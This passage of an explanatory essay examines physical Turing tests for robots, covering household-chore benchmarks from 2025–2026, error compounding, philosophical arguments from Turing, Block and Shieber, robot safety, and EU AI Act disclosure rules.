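People do most of this without thinking, partly because they can feel what they are holding, but many robots can't. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* (2025), the roboticist Benjie Holson noted that robots trained on human demonstrations typically had no sense of touch and little control of individual fingers. He guessed from videos that they were accurate to 1 to 3 cm, which is accurate enough to handle a towel but not a fork a few millimetres thick. Some newer robots have better sensors. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a humanoid with cameras in its palms and touch sensors in its fingertips.

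Even a robot that is good at every step will often fail at the whole chore. If the steps succeed or fail independently and the robot can't correct its mistakes, then:

chance of clearing the table = (chance of success at each step)^(number of steps)

With 20 steps at 99% each, the answer is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%.

| Success at each step | Success at all 20 steps | Evenings with a failure in a 30-day month |
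|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 19 |
| 99% | 82% | 5 or 6 |
| 99.9% | 98% | Fewer than 1 |

To clear the table successfully 99% of the time, the robot would have to get each step right about 99.95% of the time.

The robot does much better if it can recover from its mistakes. If it succeeds at 99% of steps and also notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, its effective success rate is 99.9% per step, and it clears the whole table 98% of the time. Engineers could therefore gain as much by teaching it to pick up a dropped fork as by making it drop forks a tenth as often. This doesn't work for mistakes the robot can't repair, such as dropping a wine glass that breaks.

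Real failures are also not independent. Dim lighting might make the robot miss the fork, the sauce and the napkin on the same evening. Its mistakes would then fall on fewer evenings, so the formula is a rough guide and probably slightly underestimates how many evenings have none.

### Where robots stood in early 2026

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, reviewed what robots could do without a human controlling them. It rated each task on a five-stage scale, from early research to production. Each rating is based on whichever robot did that task best, so no single robot can do everything in this table.

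| Task | Stage in February 2026 | Success | Speed compared with a person | New homes or objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | In production | Over 99% | Close to human | Many kinds of object, in a fixed workplace |
| Sorting packages | Validated in the lab | 95% | 4 times slower | Not shown |
| Folding laundry | Validated in the lab | 95% for T-shirts and shorts, 75% for harder items such as jeans | 5 times slower for towels, at least 10 for jeans | Yes |
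| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in the lab | Often fails at the first try | Slow, with videos sped up as much as 10 times | Yes, according to the developer |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits | No robot does the whole job | 40% slower at the dishwasher | Only for parts of the job |
| Taking out the rubbish | Significant limits | No robot does the whole job | 10 times slower | Largely untested |
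| Watering plants | Significant limits | Spills, and pours on leaves | Up to 2 times slower | Not shown |
| Cooking simple meals | Early research | Unclear | 2.5 times slower for a sandwich | Not shown |

The best results come from simple, repetitive work. One company's robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no human help, at about 60% of human speed. Another company's robot could load plates and glasses into a dishwasher but not forks and knives, so it could not have cleared the whole dinner table.

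Rivière and Denain think the main obstacle is transfer, which is how well a robot works with objects and in places it wasn't trained on. They worry less about speed at home, since a robot that takes half an hour to fold the laundry still saves its owner half an hour of folding.

Furniture assembly was also at the early research stage. Nautilus described an "IKEA Challenge" that other researchers suggested around the time of Ortiz's proposal, in which a robot would read the instructions and hold each piece in place while a person turned the screw. Ten years later, the closest match Rivière and Denain could find was a robot in Berkeley that positioned planks for a person to screw together. It could handle only one type of plank.

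Fan's test would require a robot to tidy, clean a kitchen and cook on the same day. A robot that did each job perfectly 80% of the time would complete all three about half the time. No robot came close to that 80% rate at cooking.

### Medals for chores

In September 2025, Holson set up a contest of 15 household events because he was disappointed that robot competitions were about sport. He demonstrated the events in a silver bodysuit. The events ranged from opening a door with a round knob to hanging up a dress shirt that starts with one sleeve inside out. To win a medal, a team had to send him an uncut, normal-speed video of a general-purpose robot doing the task by itself in no more than ten times the time he took.

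He expected the hardest events to take a year or more. Within about three months, Physical Intelligence had done 11 of the 15, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. Its robots went through a self-closing door, turned a sock inside out, made a peanut butter sandwich and washed a greasy pan. For most tasks, the company needed less than nine hours of new training data. The company also trained an ordinary vision-and-language model on the same tasks, without the earlier training on robot data, and that model completed none of them.

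Physical Intelligence reported the exceptions. Its robot's gripper was too wide for the shirt sleeve. The robot peeled an orange with a tool, which was against the rules, so the company didn't count that attempt. For the key event, Holson had asked for a bunch of keys to be dropped into the robot's hand, but the company let the robot pick up the key from a table.

The robots succeeded 52% of the time on average. That is enough for a medal, which requires only one good video, but a medal is better evidence of performance than of competence. Holson told Scientific American that the robots might fail with a different sock, table or lighting. Even so, the results led him to shorten his estimate for home robots from at least 15 years away to at least six.

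His second contest, *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics: Part II*, is harder. Robots have to separate an egg yolk using the shell, put a cover on a duvet within 46 minutes, and help a person carry a coffee table through a door. Readers had complained that some robots in the first round waved a sponge around without cleaning much, so one event requires robots to remove a large ketchup spill and leave no residue, which they can't do just by making convincing cleaning motions. Holson also stopped asking for videos at normal speed because companies kept speeding them up.

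### Homes the robot had never seen

Figure ran a stricter test of transfer in September 2026, when it took its humanoids into 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The robots had learned to tidy a living room, make a bed and fold towels in other places, but Figure had collected no data in these homes and did not adjust the software for them. The toys, towels and bedding were also new to the robots.

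Figure gave no credit for partly finished work, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. Depending on the task, a robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, fold the towels and put them in a basket, or pull the pillows and covers to the top third of the bed and smooth them. The robot also failed if a person stepped in for safety.

The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56% (爱范儿, *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活*, 2026). A version of the software without Figure's earlier training on human behaviour succeeded in only 9%. Salvador notes in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026) that 56% is still too low for everyday chores, and that Figure itself says the general problem isn't solved.

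The robots were probably quite good at individual steps. If they also succeeded at tidying 56% of the time, and each of 14 toys was a separate step, the compounding formula implies that they put away about 96% of the toys. That is still much worse than the 99% in the table-clearing example.

The robots were not especially slow. In one video, a robot tidied a living room in about a minute and a half, though a person handed it the basket. That time included a second attempt at a toy it had failed to pick up. Folding four towels took more than five minutes, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026).

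Figure chose the tasks and scored the trials, although it says the evaluation was blind. Its chief executive, Brett Adcock (2026), posted four hours of video from the homes. If each trial took a minute and a half, all 420 would last more than ten hours, so the video probably shows less than half of them.

Other recent results come mostly from simulated kitchens, where researchers can test many programs cheaply. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) tested a new system on 20 multi-step tasks that require a robot to move around. The system succeeded 49% of the time in arrangements it had not seen before, compared with 4% for Physical Intelligence's π0.5, a 2025 model, and 45% for a recent model from Xiaomi. On two tasks with a real robot, the new system succeeded in 13 of 20 trials.

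Simulations can also make a chore easier than it would be at home. According to the *Auriga Technical Report* (2026), the same simulated kitchens can give a program the code that tests whether it has succeeded, and live readings of the conditions that the code checks. The program can then get a reading of whether a drawer is shut, which a robot in a real kitchen has to check by looking.

Robots are also getting better at learning new tasks quickly. 极客公园's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展* describes a model from the company Generalist that can attempt a new task after one 3- to 12-second demonstration. After a robot running the model had learned to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush, researchers replaced the brush with a banana, and the robot swept with that instead. In September 2026, an OpenAI employee connected the general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and asked for a painting of the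 Golden Gate Bridge. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) calls the result after five attempts "astonishingly good". Neither example shows how often the robot would succeed.

Success rates also depend heavily on the choice of tasks. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, April 2026) reports a finding from Stanford's AI Index that robots fail at about 88% of household tasks. Figure's 56% is consistent with this finding because Figure tested three chores it had trained its robots to do.

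### Scoring a chore or guessing who did it

None of these contests and benchmarks asks whether a person could have done the work. They measure how much of a task the robot completes, which tells engineers more about what to fix. *Robocasa-Mem* (2026) uses two scores. One is the share of attempts in which the robot completes the whole task. The other divides the task into K stages and averages their success rates:

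stage completion rate = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_K) / K

Suppose a robot clears the glasses in 95% of attempts, the plates in 90%, the cutlery in 40% and the crumbs in 75%. Its stage completion rate is the average of these, 75%, and its engineers can see from the individual rates that they need to work on the cutlery. A judge who came home to the same table could only say that it didn't look right. Physical Intelligence's robots made 72% progress on average on Holson's tasks, with a success rate of 52%.

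Robocasa-Mem also doesn't require a robot to copy a human demonstration. In one task, the robot may put sugar in either of two cups, as long as it later picks the same cup. Zador's test would be stricter if living animals nearly always chose the left cup, because the robot would have to do the same.

But a score covers only what its designers thought to include. Scientific American's *The humanoid robot ‘Olympics’ is as ridiculous as it is impressive* reports that two robots at the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing beat Usain Bolt's world record time for 100 metres and then crashed into a padded wall. Their times measured only the sprint. Half of the 50 events were not sports, according to the robotics professor Jonathan Roberts, and SBS reports that judges considered whether a robot would solve a buyer's problem. That leaves more room for judgement and for disagreement between judges.

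A judge in Fan's test can notice problems that no designer listed, such as a wet phone or a cat shut in the dishwasher cupboard. She may also identify the robot by something that doesn't matter. For example, it may fold every napkin to exactly the same size, which its owner is unlikely to want changed.

Researchers could combine the two approaches. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* describes RoboArena, a service that compares robot programs in pairs and gives each a rating like a chess player's. If a human operator also competed, researchers could see how far the programs were from human performance on the same robot. They would have to check the judging, though, because volunteers evaluate the pairs, and some teams often left their assigned evaluations unfinished, according to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*.

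An unreliable robot could often pass a single round of Fan's test. Suppose a robot clears the table perfectly 82% of the time and a person does so 99% of the time. A judge sees one table cleared by each. If only one table has a flaw, she says the robot cleared it, and otherwise she guesses. She will be right about 59% of the time, so the robot will pass for the person in about 41% of rounds. If she judged each of them every evening for a month, she would find a flaw on five or six evenings with the robot and probably none with the person.

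## What passing a physical test would and would not show

Two people can watch the same robot take a package and disagree about whether it is intelligent. In his 1948 report, Turing wrote that whether we see intelligence in something depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. He added that one man might think a machine intelligent while another would not, because the second had "found out the rules of its behaviour".

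Zhang and colleagues' participants met animated characters that were all secretly run by a person, and they differed in whether they thought a person might be in control. One had spent a lot of time with virtual YouTubers, performers who appear on screen as animated characters, and suspected that the study's hidden purpose was to see whether participants could guess who was in control. Two others ruled out an operator because they thought any interaction between a person and a computer had to be pre-programmed. So whether a robot passes a test depends partly on the judges' experience and assumptions.

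### How Turing's game allows for the judge

Turing followed his remark with a small experiment in which a poor chess player plays either another poor player or a "paper machine", a person working through written rules with a pencil. He had tried something like it and thought the player might find it hard to tell which opponent he had. In *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot treats this as the first imitation game and the key to understanding the famous one.

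Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*, compares intelligence with colour. On one theory, a thing is red if it looks red to normal people in normal light. Similarly, on this reading of Turing, a computer thinks if it appears intelligent to an average interrogator, in the actual world, in a game where the interrogator can bring up almost anything. Most philosophers have instead read Turing as claiming either that thinking is just behaving in the right way, or that the right behaviour is good evidence of what is going on inside.

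People see a bully in a cardboard triangle, and this habit of seeing minds in objects could make the test too easy to pass. The game guards against it in two ways. First, the interrogator knows that one of the players is a machine and doesn't want to be fooled. In the early years of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest, judges would rather mistake a person for a machine than the reverse. Second, the interrogator also questions a person under the same conditions. If she tends to see a mind in everything, she will see one in both players, so the tendency gives the machine no advantage.

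Physical tests keep these safeguards to very different degrees:

| Test | Does the judge know a machine may be present? | Does the judge compare it with a person? |
|---|---|---|
| Handshake through a stylus | Yes | Yes, before every answer |
| Mirror game | Yes | Yes, but meets one partner at a time |
| Motion Turing Test | Yes | Yes, but rates one clip at a time |
| Talking robot in Barcelona | Yes | No, each judge met only one kind of operator |
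| Fan's tidy house | Yes | Only if researchers also send in human cleaners |
| Animated characters | Told that all of them were machines | No |
| Android behind a curtain | No | No |

Hriscu and colleagues' Barcelona experiment shows why the comparison matters. In a 1952 radio discussion, Turing said that juries should sometimes be dealing with a man, so that they couldn't answer "It must be a machine" every time without thinking. The experiment had no such safeguard against its participants' bias towards "AI".

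Even on Proudfoot's reading, a robot that passes one of these tests has not met Turing's standard, because the judge can only shake a stylus, whereas Turing's judge can bring up almost any subject. The reading also has the awkward consequence that a robot might appear intelligent to average people this year and stop doing so once they learn its rules, even though the robot hasn't changed.

### When the judge knows it is a robot

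The Garland test drops both safeguards on purpose. Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher, named it after Alex Garland, who directed the 2015 film *Ex Machina*, on which Shanahan advised. In the film, a programmer meets a robot whose mechanical body is in plain view. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, Shanahan (2024) writes that a machine passes if a person credits it with consciousness while knowing that it is an artefact. He adds that the test is neutral about whether the machine is conscious.

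A Garland test has the advantage that nobody has to hide anything. But it measures people's habit of seeing minds in robots, which Turing's game tries to cancel out by giving the judge a human player to compare with the machine. The judge in a Garland test has no such comparison, and someone who waves goodbye to a robot may already be inclined to pass it.

Shanahan would want people to spend much more than one meeting with a machine before settling how to talk about it. He compares robots with octopuses, which divers have followed for years and which a scientific review found met seven of eight criteria for sentience. The UK recognised them as sentient in law in 2022. People's attitudes changed through long acquaintance and knowledge of the animal's nervous system. Shanahan thinks robots could at least be candidates for the same change in attitude, because we can share a room with them and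 watch how they deal with unfamiliar objects, which we can't do with a chatbot. He also warns that animals had bodies and needs long before any of them had language, whereas engineers who build a robot run by a language model attach a finished model of human language to a body that needs nothing. As people learn more about how such a robot works, they may stop calling it conscious, like Turing's second man.

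### Does it behave like a human?

When a machine passes, people draw at least four conclusions: that it behaves like a human, that it is competent, that it has a mind, and that it is safe. The first seems almost automatic, since the judges looked for a difference between the machine and a human and couldn't find one.

Repetition makes the argument stronger. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber worked out how much stronger for conversation (Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*). Suppose a machine can respond sensibly to fewer than half of all possible conversations, and has to succeed in more than three-quarters of a random sample to pass. With k conversations in the sample:

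chance of passing by luck < e^(−k/16)

For 100 conversations this is about 1 in 500, and for 1,000 it is less than 1 in 10²⁷.

The calculation requires a random sample of everything a judge might do, but physical tests sample only a tiny part of that. For example, a thousand handshakes through a stylus are very good evidence about that movement only.

Barcelona also provides a counterexample, because the human operators there sounded like programs themselves. A program and a human operator can be indistinguishable because both are unlike an ordinary human. Zhang and colleagues point out that future tests with real robots have a similar problem, since a remote operator feels no pain if someone hits the robot, and so the human standard lacks a normal human reaction.

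### Can it do the job?

If a test requires a robot to take a heavy package as smoothly as a person does, the robot has to actually take the package to pass. Passing a test that includes a job is therefore evidence that the robot can do that job, and the evidence is best when the judge chooses the package.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes a chess player who shows how this can go wrong. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, copying each one's moves against the other. Both get a brilliant game, even though Jones may hardly know how to play.

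A handshake robot could do the same. It would relay the judge's hand movements to a robot in another room, where a second judge is conducting the same test, and relay that judge's movements back. Each judge would unknowingly teleoperate the other's robot and feel a real person responding. Both robots would get full marks, though neither could shake hands on its own. Test designers can prevent this by cutting the robot's outside connections.

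People who only see a recording have even less evidence. Shieber notes that a Turing test convinces only the person who asks the questions, because a third party can't rule out what language researchers call a "cooked demo". Somebody watching a video of a robot catching a thrown package doesn't know whether the thrower and the robot rehearsed it.

### Does it have a mind?

The case for inferring a mind is Harnad's argument that we should judge a robot by what it does, as we judge a neighbour.

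Block's main counterexample is a machine that works entirely from memory. Its programmers would list every conversation that two people could type in an hour, then keep those in which one side's replies are always sensible. The number of these is vast but finite. For consistency, the programmers might write down what one person, such as Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha, would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins that way and types the next line. It would pass any one-hour test, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers came up with every clever remark.

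Searle's Chinese Room was about whether following a program could ever amount to understanding. Block's argument is narrower, and his example is harder to reject because the machine only looks things up. Someone who believes that some computers think can still agree that this one doesn't.

Block extends the idea to robots. A camera that records a grid of black and white dots can produce only a finite number of pictures, and so only a finite number of picture sequences in an hour. The same is true of touch and sound if the measurements are fine enough. Programmers could in principle list every sequence and store a sensible movement for each. The robot would then act like a person in every situation without any thought of its own.

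The usual reply is that nobody could build a memorising machine. Turing and his colleague Max Newman discussed this problem in 1952, when Newman pointed out that their computer would need thousands of millions of years to work through every possible game of chess. The problem is worse for conversation. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) calculated that a memorising machine would run out of replies after about 27 seconds of talk, even if it stored each bit at the smallest scale known to physics. With a more realistic density and a radius of one mile, it would last less than six seconds.

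The number of possible physical interactions also quickly becomes too large to memorize. Suppose a judge handing over a package can do one of ten things every half-second, such as pulling back, letting go or tilting it. A one-minute handover contains 120 of these choices, so there are 10¹²⁰ possible handovers. Shieber estimates that the whole universe could hold about that many bits. The real number of handovers would be larger, because judges have more than ten options and packages vary in weight.

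A designer could save space by storing one response for many similar situations. But the robot would then need to recognise which situations are similar, and the more it does this, the less it resembles a simple machine such as a toaster.

This reply depends on the judge being free to act. A robot needs very little memory to pass a test in which the judge does nothing, and one robot has come close. In the second pointing experiment by Wykowska and colleagues, the "human" timing came from recordings, with nobody at the controls. Similarly, a robot that could accurately replay one recorded jump might do well in a five-second clip. Block's objection is therefore weakest against an open-ended test like Harnad's, but it is a practical problem for the short, fixed tests that researchers have run.

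Block accepts that his machine is physically impossible, but replies that one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition of intelligence. That seems right, but it matters little to someone judging a real robot. *Rethinking Turing's test* also mentions Drew McDermott's reply that a table large enough to do all this might be equivalent to a very clever program. If so, the toaster comparison is unfair.

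Block has another example, which storage limits don't rule out. A computer calculates the path of every particle in your body and uses the results to control a robot, which behaves exactly as you would. He thinks this computer isn't intelligent, because it is doing physics rather than philosophy. Many readers will disagree, since the calculation would reproduce everything that happens in your brain. The Aunt Bertha case was easy to judge because we knew that nothing like thinking was going on inside, but we don't know that about this computer. To judge whether a robot that passed had a mind, we would want to look at how it works as well as what it did.

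### Is it safe?

People hand each other knives, hot drinks and babies every day and rarely hurt anyone. If a robot responds just as a careful person does, including when something goes wrong, it should be about as safe as that person.

But a test can be too short to reveal a rare, serious failure. Suppose a robot handles packages so naturally that judges can't tell it from a human operator, but once in 10,000 handovers it misreads a sensor and crushes someone's fingers. A test with 200 handovers has a 2% chance of revealing this. In a hospital, where the robot might do 100 handovers a day, it would injure someone about every 100 days. To be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 10,000, researchers would need about 30,000 handovers without an injury. Shieber's formula doesn't solve this problem, because it establishes that a machine usually responds well, which doesn't rule out rare injuries.

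A robot can also be safe and fail every test. If an arm moved slowly at a constant speed, beeped before it started, and couldn't push hard enough to bruise anyone, a judge would identify it as a robot at once. Some safety features require a robot to behave in ways that people don't. Digit 5, for example, drops to its knees when someone comes near.

Passing the test could make a robot more dangerous if people then overtrust it. Someone who has seen it handle a package the way a nurse would may let it move a patient's arm.

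### Does the test reward concealment?

A designer who wants a robot to pass has a reason to hide any sign that it is a machine, even signs that users would be better off seeing. Researchers have already made machines worse for this purpose, by slowing the Barcelona program's replies and adding random errors to the wrist-tracking robot's movements. This was reasonable in an experiment, but fake hesitation in a product gives the owner false information about when the robot is unsure.

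Defenders of human-like movement can reply that it helps people predict what a robot will do. We have a lifetime's experience of watching people move, so when a robot slows down before grasping a cup, as a person does, we can tell that it is about to take hold. Shanahan similarly accepts that treating a machine as if it had a mind can help us explain and predict its behaviour, but he objects when doing so creates false expectations.

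The reply is reasonable, but it only supports making movements legible. Dragan and colleagues' experiments showed that even a dot can move legibly without passing for a person. Engineers who want people to predict a robot's movements could measure how early and how accurately people do so, without hiding its metal fingers.

### What people have to be told

In the European Union, companies that put such a robot on the market can no longer hide that it is an AI system. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system. The aim is to reduce deception and manipulation, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026).

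The duty applies to robots. The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* lists humanoid robots and companion devices among the examples, and explains that the Commission's guidelines cover physical interaction as well as interaction by sight or sound. The guidelines exclude simple automation that doesn't count as AI. A legal commentary on Mondaq, which also mentions AI companions and pets, says providers must inform people clearly and no later than the first interaction.

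There is an exception if the use of AI would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. A bare metal arm that answers questions might qualify, but its metal fingers show only that it is a machine, and a person could be controlling it. A robot that passes a Physical Turing test face to face would struggle to qualify. Its result is evidence that observant people can't tell it uses AI, so the case for a label gets stronger the better the robot does.

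The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the last word on what the Act means. But breaking the duty itself can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm William Fry's *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published* (2026).

The rule fits some of the physical tests better than others. In Fan's example, the robot finishes before you get home, so you may never interact with it directly. Buyers of a teleoperated home robot most need to know that an employee in a headset sometimes takes over, and a notice that the robot uses AI doesn't disclose this. A label also can't prevent a Garland pass, because the judge in that test already knows what it says.
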